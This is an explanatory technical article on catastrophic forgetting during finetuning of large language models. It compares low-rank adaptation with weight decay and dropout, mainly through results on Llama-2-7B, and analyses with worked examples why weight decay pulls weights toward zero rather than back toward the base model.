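# Weight decay, dropout and low-rank adaptation as protection against forgetting in large language models

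## Finetuning, forgetting and the methods compared

A large language model usually gets its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict text from a very large and mixed collection of documents, producing the base model. Finetuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as programming exercises or mathematics problems. This is the usual way to make a general model good at something specific, but it can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, because it adjusts the same numbers, called weights, that encode everything the base model can do. Researchers call this damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989.

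*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared three common techniques that might limit forgetting in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. It found that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limited forgetting, while weight decay and dropout hardly did.

Developers care about drift from the base model partly because finetuning can unintentionally undo earlier training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on a safety task, then on a harmless question-answering task, and then retested it on the safety task. In the worst case, training on a quiz of everyday knowledge lowered the model's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that probe for social stereotypes, by 47 percentage points, to 51%. When they trained in the opposite order, the quiz score dropped by 17 points. Results for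 other pairs of tasks varied a good deal, and scores on one safety task, which required free-form replies, never fell by more than 5 points. The safety training used only 2,261 examples, so a model with more of it might forget less. But these losses came from ordinary finetuning on harmless questions, which is what many people do with the open models they download.

We write θ₀ for all the weights of the base model, θ for the weights after finetuning, and Δθ = θ − θ₀ for the change. The simplest method, full finetuning, lets every weight change. Training starts at θ₀ and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the new data. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step.

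### Low-rank adaptation

Most of the weights sit in matrices. A matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers, and a model like Llama-2-7B applies hundreds of such matrices in sequence. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W₀ and train only an added product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + γAB

Here A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The factor γ is a fixed scale, usually α/r for some constant α that the user picks. One of the two thin matrices starts with random entries and the other with zeros, so the product is zero at first and training begins exactly at the base model. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, with the letters swapped. The method is the same.)

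A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in Llama-2-7B, holds 16,777,216 weights. At r = 16, LoRA trains only the 131,072 numbers in A and B (4096 × 16 each), or 0.78% of the full count. At r = 256, the highest rank Biderman and colleagues used, the share is 12.5%.

The rank also limits what the added product can do. B reduces the layer's input from 4,096 numbers to 16, and A expands those 16 back to 4,096. The part of the input that B discards has no effect on the correction, so the finetuned matrix acts exactly as W₀ did in at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent directions an input can take. In the remaining directions, the rank does not limit how large the correction can become during training.

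LoRA follows the same gradient as full finetuning, but through a filter. (The gradient, G, lists how the loss responds to each weight.) Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, as He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, show, one step changes the product AB by roughly

−ηγ(AAᵀG + GBᵀB)

where ᵀ marks a matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Full finetuning would step along −ηG. With LoRA, only the parts of G that pass through the current A and B get into the weights.

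Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save memory, not to prevent forgetting. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also guessed that the weight change needed for a new task has low rank anyway, in which case restricting the rank would do little harm to learning. That guess has been fairly accurate in some settings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full finetuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. That figure measures improvement on the new data only, not whether the models kept their old abilities.

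### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay shrinks every trained weight by a small fraction at each step, in addition to the step that lowers the loss:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

The coefficient λ sets the strength of weight decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value for training language models. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999999 at every step, so a thousand steps shrink it by about 0.1% if gradient updates don't offset the decay.

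Many papers call the current form of weight decay "decoupled" because it is applied separately from the loss. An older way to keep weights small is to add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With plain gradient descent, this penalty produces exactly the shrinking step above. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced AdamW, which applies the shrinking separately so that all weights shrink at the same rate.

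"Decoupled" has a second sense that matters for reading published settings. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, as in the formula above. Composer, the MosaicML library that Biderman and colleagues trained with, does not. MosaicML therefore advises much smaller coefficients in *composer.optim.decoupled weight decay*, its reference page for these optimizers, and its *Decoupled Weight Decay* calls PyTorch's choice a bug. Under Composer's convention, a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ removes 0.01% of each weight per step at the peak learning rate. This is a hundred times as much as the 0.1 in the example above removes, even though the coefficient is a thousand times smaller.

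Dropout works on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. At each training step it sets a random share p of them to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

where hᵢ is an activation and mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.1 the survivors grow by a factor of 1.11, which keeps the average of each activation where it was. Once training ends, dropout is switched off. The original version, from Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, dropped half of the units for every training example and made its correction at test time. Attention dropout, the kind in the Llama-2-7B comparison, applies the mask to attention weights, which set how much each position in a text draws on the other positions.

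### Penalties, constraints and overfitting

LoRA limits the rank of the change that finetuning can make to a weight matrix. If the best change for the new task has rank 500, a LoRA run with r = 16 cannot produce it, however long training lasts and however much the loss would fall. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but training can still reach any set of weights that reduces the loss on the new data enough to outweigh the penalty. Dropout is harder to classify. It adds noise that acts like a penalty on solutions that depend heavily on a few activations, but it doesn't rule out any set of weights.

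A constraint does not necessarily protect more strongly than a penalty. A heavy penalty can hold a model closer to its starting point than a loose constraint can, and LoRA limits only the rank of the change, not its size. The target of a penalty also matters. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas some other penalties pull them toward the base model's weights, θ₀.

Weight decay and dropout were also meant to address another problem, overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind, typically because it has memorized chance details of the training set. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting in *Dropout*, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes the L2 penalty as a way to control weight growth and prevent overfitting. Loshchilov and Hutter tested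 AdamW on unseen images from the same collections used for training, where its error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms.

Forgetting is a loss of performance on kinds of examples that are not in the finetuning data. Suppose a model finetuned on Python exercises solves new Python exercises as well as the ones it trained on, but has become worse at commonsense questions. This model has forgotten without overfitting. There is no particular reason to expect a regularizer that closes the gap between training and test exercises to help with the commonsense questions, since nothing in the finetuning data relates to them.

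Dropout was still reasonable to try. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) argued that it should reduce forgetting through its effect on the shape of the loss, and a training recipe that included it did well in their small image classifiers. They expected less from weight decay. Their argument relies on an approximation that much of the later work on language models also uses.

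### Why the same distance can cost little or much

Let L be the loss on the old data, the kind of text the base model learned from. For a small change Δθ, a standard expansion gives

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)ᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

The middle term is the slope of the old loss at the base model. Pretraining has spent a very long time reducing that loss, so the slope should be close to zero and the term drops out. The rise in the old loss, which is the forgetting, is then about

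½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. It measures curvature, or how sharply the old loss rises as the weights move away from θ₀ in each direction.

Moving two weights the same distance can cause different amounts of forgetting. Suppose a model has two weights, and the curvature of the old loss is 100 along the first and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005, a hundredth as much.

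In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) express the rise in the old loss as half the squared distance the weights move times the curvature in the direction of travel. Finetuning can therefore cause less forgetting if the weights move a shorter distance or move where the old loss is flatter. To study the effect of flatness, they pretrained pairs of models with 60 million weights, one with a standard optimizer and one with an optimizer that seeks out flat regions, and finetuned both on code. When the two had learned the code equally well, the old loss had risen by about 0.5 in the standard model and 0.1 in the other. They attribute the gap to lower curvature along the finetuning path, not to a shorter path. Ung and colleagues report a related pattern in Llama-2-7B. The tasks with the sharpest curvature tended to suffer the most forgetting,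 though the study covered only six tasks and estimated the curvature from 50 examples.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights change a lot. In the 60-million-weight models that Watts and colleagues tested, it usually predicted more forgetting than they measured. Its predictions were close at low finetuning learning rates and became less accurate as the rate rose. It seems safest to treat the formula as good for small changes and rough for large ones.

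H is also hard to use directly, because for 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this infeasible and instead uses the Fisher information, a substitute computed from gradients. The full Fisher information is also too large to store.

LoRA, weight decay and dropout do not use H. A rank-16 LoRA update could lie along the steepest or the flattest directions of the old loss. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero regardless of the curvature. Dropout changes the gradients, and therefore the training path, in ways that are hard to predict. The formula explains how any of these methods could reduce forgetting, but whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

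### Scoring learning and forgetting

An experiment needs separate scores for learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues used benchmark accuracy for both. They measured learning on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running tests on the model's code, or on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge).

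The alternative is to measure loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a much higher loss than the base model's on data from outside the finetuning domain, and Watts and colleagues use the loss on held-out pretraining text. Loss picks up small changes that leave every multiple-choice answer the same. Accuracy is closer to what users notice, but it covers only the abilities tested. The two measures can disagree, so it helps to know which one a result depends on.

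Methods are hard to compare on both learning and forgetting, because almost every method can be set to forget less by learning less. A lower learning rate or a shorter run, for example, generally reduces both. A single pair of scores therefore reflects both the method and its settings.

This example compares two hypothetical methods, P and Q, each run at three learning rates. Learning is measured by accuracy on the new task, and retention by accuracy on the old tasks, where the base model scored 66.

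| Learning rate | P: learning | P: retention | Q: learning | Q: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 65 | 30 | 64 |
| Middle | 45 | 62 | 38 | 62 |
| High | 50 | 54 | 44 | 60 |

Every Q run in the table has a P run that is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so P with a lower learning rate is the better choice for high retention. For example, P at the middle rate scores 45 for learning and 62 for retention, while the Q run that learns most scores 44 and 60. A researcher who follows the usual practice and compares each method at the setting where it learns best will miss this. That comparison sets P at 50 and 54 against Q at 44 and 60, so Q appears to learn less and forget less, and the researcher may well recommend it for protecting the base model. Comparing P at the low rate with Q at the high rate would have made P look like the cautious method, although only the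 choice of checkpoint would have changed.

The remedy is to compare whole learning-forgetting frontiers. To draw a method's frontier, one runs it at many settings, plots each run's learning and forgetting scores, and keeps the points that no other run of the same method beats. One method is better than another at a given level of learning if its frontier shows more retention there. Watts and colleagues use a simple version of this comparison, in which they fix a target finetuning loss and report the least forgetting among all runs that reach it. Frontiers can cross, in which case the better method depends on how much learning the user needs.

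Researchers also choose which runs to include in a frontier. Biderman et al. plotted runs of different lengths and LoRA runs of different ranks, each at a learning rate selected beforehand. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) plotted runs across a grid of learning rates, along with checkpoints saved partway through each run. The wider search comes closer to showing the best a method can do, but it favors whichever method had more runs, since the best of fifty noisy scores tends to beat the best of five. It also assumes that users can run such a search themselves. He et al. found LoRA and its variants far more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings, so someone who tries only one or two rates may get results far from LoRA's frontier.

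## The 2024 comparison on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues mainly wanted to compare LoRA with full finetuning on hard material. Much of the earlier evidence that LoRA matched full finetuning came from simple classification tasks and models with fewer than 340 million weights, and the few studies of larger models had conflicting results. The team chose programming and mathematics, where Llama-2-7B starts out weak and has a lot to learn. They tested weight decay and dropout in a smaller experiment on one of the datasets.

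### Data, tests and settings

The study used four main datasets, two of code and two of mathematics. StarCoder-Python and OpenWebMath are large collections of raw text, and training on them works like pretraining. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K and MetaMathQA are much smaller sets of questions with worked answers, the usual material for teaching a model to follow instructions. The table gives sizes in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

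| Dataset | Contents | Tokens | Test of learning | Learning rate, full finetuning | Learning rate, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-Python | Python code from GitHub | 20 billion | HumanEval | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| OpenWebMath | Mathematical web pages | 14.7 billion, repeated to reach 20 billion | GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K | Programming questions and answers | 73 million | HumanEval | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ at r = 256) |
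| MetaMathQA | Math word problems and solutions | 103 million | GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ (5 × 10⁻⁵ at r = 256) |

MetaMathQA is unusually similar to its test. It contains 395,000 question-answer pairs, which GPT-3.5 produced by rewording and extending problems from the training sets of GSM8K and a second mathematics collection. GPT-4 produced Magicoder's questions by repeatedly rewriting a set of programming exercises to make them harder.

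The retention score is based on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag has four options per question, ARC-Challenge usually has four and WinoGrande has two, so random guessing would average about 33%. LoRA runs that had barely trained scored about 65%, which is a reasonable estimate of the base model's score. A model that dropped from 65% to 49% would therefore lose about half of the base model's advantage over guessing.

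Biderman and colleagues trained with LionW, an optimizer that uses only the sign of a running average of the gradients. Each step moves every weight up or down by the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, so the learning rate directly limits how far the weights can move. They chose the learning rates by how well the model learned the new task. The LoRA rates apply to the entries of the two thin matrices, so they are not directly comparable with the full finetuning rates.

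On the two question-and-answer datasets, they trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs (passes through the data). In each run the learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell to 1% of its peak. A 4-epoch score therefore comes from a finished run, not from a snapshot 4 epochs into a 16-epoch run, when the learning rate would have been much higher.

The study exists in two versions, and their results differ. In the first, from May 2024, LoRA adapted only two of the three weight matrices in each feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. The journal version adapts all three. When a reader asked about the omission, one author predicted that including the missing matrix would increase both learning and forgetting. The abstract's claim that LoRA falls well short of full finetuning also changed, from "in most settings"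 to "the standard low-rank settings". The scores below are from the journal version.

### Weight decay and dropout against LoRA

To test regularizers, Biderman and colleagues fully finetuned Llama-2-7B on Magicoder with weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, or with attention dropout of 0.05 or 0.1. They compared these runs with plain full finetuning, which had no weight decay, and with LoRA at r = 16 and r = 256. They trained for 1 to 16 epochs.

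Neither dropout nor weight decay helped much. With dropout, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did under plain full finetuning. Weight decay also gave similar results at first, but they grew worse at 8 and 16 epochs. LoRA at r = 16 learned less than any of the others and forgot less. LoRA at r = 256 learned about as much as full finetuning and still forgot less.

The next table shows retention, in percent, for plain full finetuning and for LoRA at three ranks.

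| Epochs | LoRA, r = 16 | LoRA, r = 64 | LoRA, r = 256 | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 64.6 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 44.6 |
| 16 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 41.4 |

At r = 16, the LoRA model had high retention but learned much less. After 4 epochs it solved 35.8% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 41.7% at r = 64, 49.8% at r = 256 and 47.0% for full finetuning. Judging from r = 16 alone, LoRA might have forgotten less only because it learned less.

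The result at r = 256 is harder to explain that way. Full finetuning took 8 epochs to reach 49.7% on HumanEval, practically the same score LoRA reached after 4. By then its retention was 44.6%, compared with 63.1% for LoRA. The base model started at 65%, and guessing would score 33%, so full finetuning had lost nearly two thirds of the base model's ability on these tests, and LoRA about 6%.

The match on HumanEval is approximate, because the test has 164 problems and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The three retention tests have more than 12,000 questions in total, so the sampling error of their average is below 1 point. Scores also vary between training runs, but the tables give one score per setting and no spread across random seeds, so this variation can't be estimated. Still, a gap of 18.5 points is large compared with any plausible noise.

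Stopping full finetuning earlier would not have closed the gap, at least among the durations tested and at this learning rate. After one epoch, the fully finetuned model's score had already fallen to 59.5%, below that of the LoRA model (r = 256) after four epochs.

LoRA's protection also weakened with longer training. Between 4 and 8 epochs, retention at r = 256 fell by 8 points. After 16 epochs, retention at both r = 64 and r = 256 had dropped to about 51%, as low as full finetuning after 4 epochs. Only the r = 16 model stayed above 60% throughout.

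### Results on the other datasets

Full finetuning caused more forgetting on Magicoder than on the other datasets, where LoRA's advantage was much smaller or absent. The table below pairs a LoRA run at r = 256 with a full finetuning run that had similar learning, similar retention or both. Learning is measured by HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and all scores are percentages.

| Dataset | LoRA run | Learning | Retention | Full finetuning run | Learning | Retention |
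|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder | 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 | 8 epochs | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| StarCoder-Python | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| OpenWebMath | 20 billion tokens | 20.2 | 61.6 | 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| MetaMathQA | 4 epochs | 62.5 | 59.9 | 2 epochs | 64.1 | 59.9 |

On StarCoder-Python, LoRA scored about 2 points higher on retention than full finetuning at the same level of learning, but needed five times as much training to reach that level. After 20 billion tokens, full finetuning reached 26.3% on HumanEval, far above any LoRA run, but its retention had fallen to 54.5%.

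On OpenWebMath, full finetuning did clearly better than LoRA. After all 20 billion tokens, the two methods had forgotten equally little, and full finetuning was 9 points ahead on GSM8K. Full finetuning on only 4 billion tokens gave 22.4% on GSM8K and 62.9% retention, both higher than LoRA at r = 256 after 8, 16 or 20 billion tokens. The r = 16 model retained the most, at 63.7%, but it had hardly learned anything, scoring 15.8% on GSM8K against the base model's 14.5%.

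On MetaMathQA, the two methods are closer to a tie. Full finetuning reached the highest GSM8K score of any run, 64.2% after 4 epochs. In the table's pairing at equal retention, it leads by 1.6 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on GSM8K. LoRA did better at slightly lower levels of learning. For instance, 4 epochs at r = 64 gave 62.4% on GSM8K and 60.8% retention, both higher than full finetuning's 1-epoch run. The two frontiers appear to cross, and neither method is far ahead anywhere.

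Biderman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the mathematics results differ from the code results. One is that mathematical text contains more ordinary English, so training on it moves the model less far from what it had already learned. This fits OpenWebMath, which includes many full English sentences. The other is that GSM8K may be too easy to measure the more advanced mathematics a model learns from the data, but this would explain only the learning scores, not the low forgetting.

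The learning rates may also explain the heavy forgetting on Magicoder. Full finetuning used 5 × 10⁻⁵ on Magicoder and 10⁻⁵ on MetaMathQA, and under LionW a rate five times as high means steps five times as long. The forgetting could come from the code, the longer steps or both. The study cannot separate these causes because it used a different rate for each dataset.

A fifth dataset, the Tülu-v2 mixture of instructions and conversations, fits the same pattern. Full finetuning used an even lower learning rate on it, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and forgetting was mild. After 2 epochs, full finetuning had 66.0% retention, slightly more than any LoRA model, and the best GSM8K score, 32.4%. After 6 epochs, its retention had fallen to 62.1%, while LoRA at r = 16 still had 65.7%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, all the LoRA models scored within one standard error of full finetuning, but the test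 has only 80 questions and would miss small differences.

Full finetuning caused the most forgetting when the training data was Magicoder. After 4 epochs, retention was 51.2%, compared with 59.0% for MetaMathQA and 65.2% for Tülu. That much forgetting made Magicoder a sensible dataset for testing regularizers, but the results leave open whether weight decay or dropout would do better under gentler training.

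### Diversity of the generated code

Forgetting can also show up as a narrower range of outputs. A base model asked many times for the same program will produce many different attempts, but finetuning can make it repeat a few. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of this diversity than full finetuning did. They read this as another sign that LoRA keeps a model's behavior close to the base model's.

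They also checked whether the diversity helped to solve problems. They took the models trained on Magicoder for 4 epochs, sampled 256 solutions to each HumanEval problem, and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions passes the tests. For a problem with c correct solutions among n samples, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a model is the average over all problems.

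Varied answers raise pass@k more as k grows. Suppose one model solves every problem in 32 of its 256 attempts, while another solves an eighth of the problems every time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 12.5%, but pass@16 is about 89% for the first model and still 12.5% for the second.

Full finetuning stayed ahead of LoRA at every k. If LoRA's extra diversity were useful in this way, one would expect LoRA to overtake full finetuning at large k. The gap did narrow once k passed 16, which is consistent with LoRA's outputs being more varied, but gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach 100%.

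In the matched comparison above, LoRA at r = 256 scored slightly higher than full finetuning after 4 epochs. Those answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model stick closely to its most probable answers. The diversity experiment used a temperature of 0.8, which produces more random output, and full finetuning was ahead even at k = 1. So although the difference in retention is solid, the claim that LoRA at r = 256 learned as much as full finetuning is a little fragile.

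### Limits of the regularizer test

The finding that LoRA protects better than weight decay and dropout comes from tests on one model and one dataset. Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA with full finetuning in some tests on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, but they tested weight decay and dropout only on the 7-billion-weight model.

The 2024 comparison also covered only two strengths of each regularizer, the stronger being twice the weaker. Much stronger regularization might protect the model more but make it learn less. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports a wider search on a different model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, finetuned on a collection of short Python problems called MBPP. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 0.5 and dropout from 0.05 to 0.5. The paper concludes that the two regularizers are hard to tune for the new task and an unrelated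 one (competition mathematics) at the same time. However, the finetuned models also got worse on MBPP's own test problems, which means they were overfitting. The search is therefore a poor guide to cases like Magicoder, where the model clearly learned something from finetuning.

The learning rate is probably the comparison's most important limitation. The published settings give 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full finetuning on Magicoder, and the regularized runs presumably used the same rate, since they were also full finetuning on that data. A rate chosen for the best HumanEval score may be well above the one that best balances learning and forgetting. Liu and colleagues reproduced the 2024 pattern when they gave each method only its best rate for learning, but full finetuning outperformed LoRA once they allowed lower rates. Their objection concerns LoRA's advantage over full finetuning, but it also affects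 the regularizers, because a mild regularizer may have little influence on weights when each update is large.

The winning method, LoRA, was also not tested entirely on its own, since its listed settings for all four main datasets include dropout of 0.05. This probably matters little, because attention dropout of the same strength did so little for full finetuning. But LoRA's dropout works somewhat differently. In the standard LoRA software, it applies only to the input to the added matrices, and the frozen base matrix still receives its input intact.

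It is also hard to say what made LoRA work, because the test varied the rank of the weight change, the learning rate and the way gradients reach the weights all together when it compared LoRA at r = 256 with full finetuning. Biderman and colleagues found that full finetuning produced weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update, but they offered this as a possible reason for the gap in learning and did not test whether it causes forgetting.

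The study did not include a penalty for moving away from the base model. It found that weight decay and dropout, two common remedies for overfitting, did little to reduce forgetting during training on Magicoder, but this does not show that regularization in general is ineffective.

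## Weight decay pulls toward zero, not toward the base model

Weight decay shrinks a weight at every step, even if the loss on the training data doesn't depend on it. This does little harm in pretraining, because the data covers everything the model is meant to learn. In finetuning, it can gradually shrink weights that matter only for the old skills.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1 after pretraining. The new task uses only w₁, and its loss is ½(w₁ − 1.5)², which is lowest at w₁ = 1.5. An old skill uses only w₂ and works only if w₂ stays at 1. Since w₂ does not appear in the new task's loss, its gradient is zero throughout finetuning.

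With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay multiplies w₂ by 0.999 at each step. After t steps,

w₂ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt)

A penalty toward the base model instead moves each weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its starting value:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

This step leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has never moved from its starting value. The table follows both weights under the two penalties.

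| Steps | w₁, weight decay | w₂, weight decay | w₁, pull toward θ₀ | w₂, pull toward θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1 |

Both penalties keep w₁ a little below 1.5, so both make the model somewhat worse at the new task. By step 500, w₁ has practically settled. Further training doesn't improve performance on the new task, but under weight decay it keeps destroying the old skill.

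The two penalties are closely related. The decay step can be split into two parts:

−ηλθ = ηλ(θ₀ − θ) − ηλθ₀

Weight decay's pull on the weights, −λθ, is the sum of −λ(θ − θ₀) and −λθ₀, where λ is the decay strength and θ₀ is the base model's weights. The first term pulls the weights toward the base model. The second is a constant push in the direction from θ₀ to zero, however far the weights have moved. At the start of finetuning, θ equals θ₀, so the first term is zero and only the second acts on the weights.

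The damage can be hard to notice in a short run. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 1 along w₂. By the curvature formula, the old loss has risen by 0.005 after 100 steps and by 0.2 after 1,000. While the shrinkage is small, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the damage grows with the square of that number. Doubling the length of a short run therefore makes the damage about four times as large.

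*How to set AdamW's weight decay* gives another way to see the same process. It shows that weights trained with AdamW are a moving average of recent updates. If uₜ is the optimizer's rescaled gradient at step t, the update can be written as

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ + ηλ(−uₜ/λ)

Each step keeps most of the old average and mixes in a little of the newest update. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 1,000 in the example. It also includes the starting point, which in finetuning is the base model, with a share of (1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps. A long enough run with weight decay therefore gradually replaces the base model with the finetuning updates.

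In real networks, many weights serve both old and new skills, and the new data keeps those weights in place. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) discusses a simple case, the function y = |x|. One model could represent it as k|x|, with a single slope k for both sides, while another could use separate slopes for positive and negative x. If we finetune both with weight decay on positive x only, the data keeps k close to 1 in the first model, so the negative side stays correct too. In the second model, no data supports the slope for negative x, so it decays like w₂.

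Lehman and Stanley argue that ordinary training tends to produce networks that store one regularity in several separate places. They compared such networks with others that stored each regularity once, on a one-dimensional curve and on images. When they repeatedly finetuned the networks on part of the input, those that stored each regularity once forgot substantially less, as long as the new data was compatible with their organization. The networks were tiny, and some were built by hand. But if large language models are as fragmented as Lehman and Stanley suspect, finetuning on a narrow dataset will leave many weights with nothing to counter decay, and they will shrink.

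### How far the weights shrank in the 2024 runs

Gradual shrinkage of the weights could explain why the Llama-2-7B runs with weight decay got worse only at 8 and 16 epochs, if the decay was strong enough. Whether it was strong enough depends on how the training software applied the coefficient.

Composer does not multiply the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate, but according to MosaicML's *DecoupledAdamW* page, the coefficient still follows the learning rate's schedule. That page covers only Adam, and Biderman and colleagues used a Lion optimizer, listed in their settings as decoupled_lionw. Composer's open-source module of decoupled optimizers (MosaicML, 2022) includes only versions of Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent, so the Lion version probably comes from LLM Foundry, another MosaicML library that the team used.

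The Lion version therefore probably follows the same convention, judging by its name and the coefficients. Optax, a widely used optimizer library, has a Lion optimizer with a default coefficient of 0.001, ten times the larger value in the 2024 test. It recommends learning rates 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's and decay coefficients 3 to 10 times larger. That advice makes sense if the software multiplies the learning rate by the decay coefficient, since their product then stays about the same. Under such a convention, a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ would have shrunk the Llama weights by less than 0.001% over the longest run, which is too little to have any effect, and it would be odd to test a regularizer at that strength.

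The shrinkage also depends on the number of steps. Biderman and colleagues list 193 batches per epoch, and 3,088 for 16 epochs. Dividing Magicoder's roughly 110,000 examples by the batch size of 192 gives 573 steps per epoch, so they presumably packed about three examples into each training sequence. Ignoring this packing would give about 9,170 steps for the longest run and a shrinkage of 37%, which is far too high.

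The learning rate averaged about half its peak because it warmed up and then fell along a cosine curve. If weight decay followed the same schedule, 3,088 steps had the effect of 1,558 steps at full strength. The table shows how much a weight would have shrunk by the end of each run if its gradients did nothing to offset the decay.

| Epochs | Steps | Shrinkage at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Shrinkage at λ = 10⁻⁴ |
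|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 386 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 772 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 1,544 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 3,088 | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The published settings list no separate learning-rate schedule for the runs with weight decay, so the table assumes they used the same one as plain full finetuning. With a constant learning rate, the largest figure would be 27%.

A 14% loss is large enough to matter. Attention scores, for example, depend on the product of two weight matrices. If both matrices shrank by 14.4%, the scores would shrink by 27%, and the model's attention would differ less between relevant and irrelevant words. The timing also fits, because if damage grows with the square of the shrinkage, it would be about 14 times as large after 16 epochs as after 4. Weight decay could therefore do harm in the longer runs even if it looked harmless in the shorter ones.

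However, gradients can easily offset decay of this strength. For a weight of 0.02, a 14.4% loss is a change of about 0.003, which 58 Lion steps in the opposite direction would undo at the peak learning rate. Only weights that matter little for fitting the finetuning data should shrink by the full amount. This makes it harder to explain why the runs with weight decay got worse overall, not just on the retention tests. Perhaps writing code and answering commonsense questions both depend on weights that training on the Magicoder data does little to maintain, but no one has tested this.

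Shrinkage toward zero is a plausible but unproven explanation for the late deterioration. Comparing the final size of the weights in the runs with and without decay would show whether they shrank as calculated. A more informative experiment would repeat the 16-epoch run with the same coefficient and schedule, but decay the weights toward θ₀ instead of zero. The deterioration should then disappear if shrinkage toward zero caused it.

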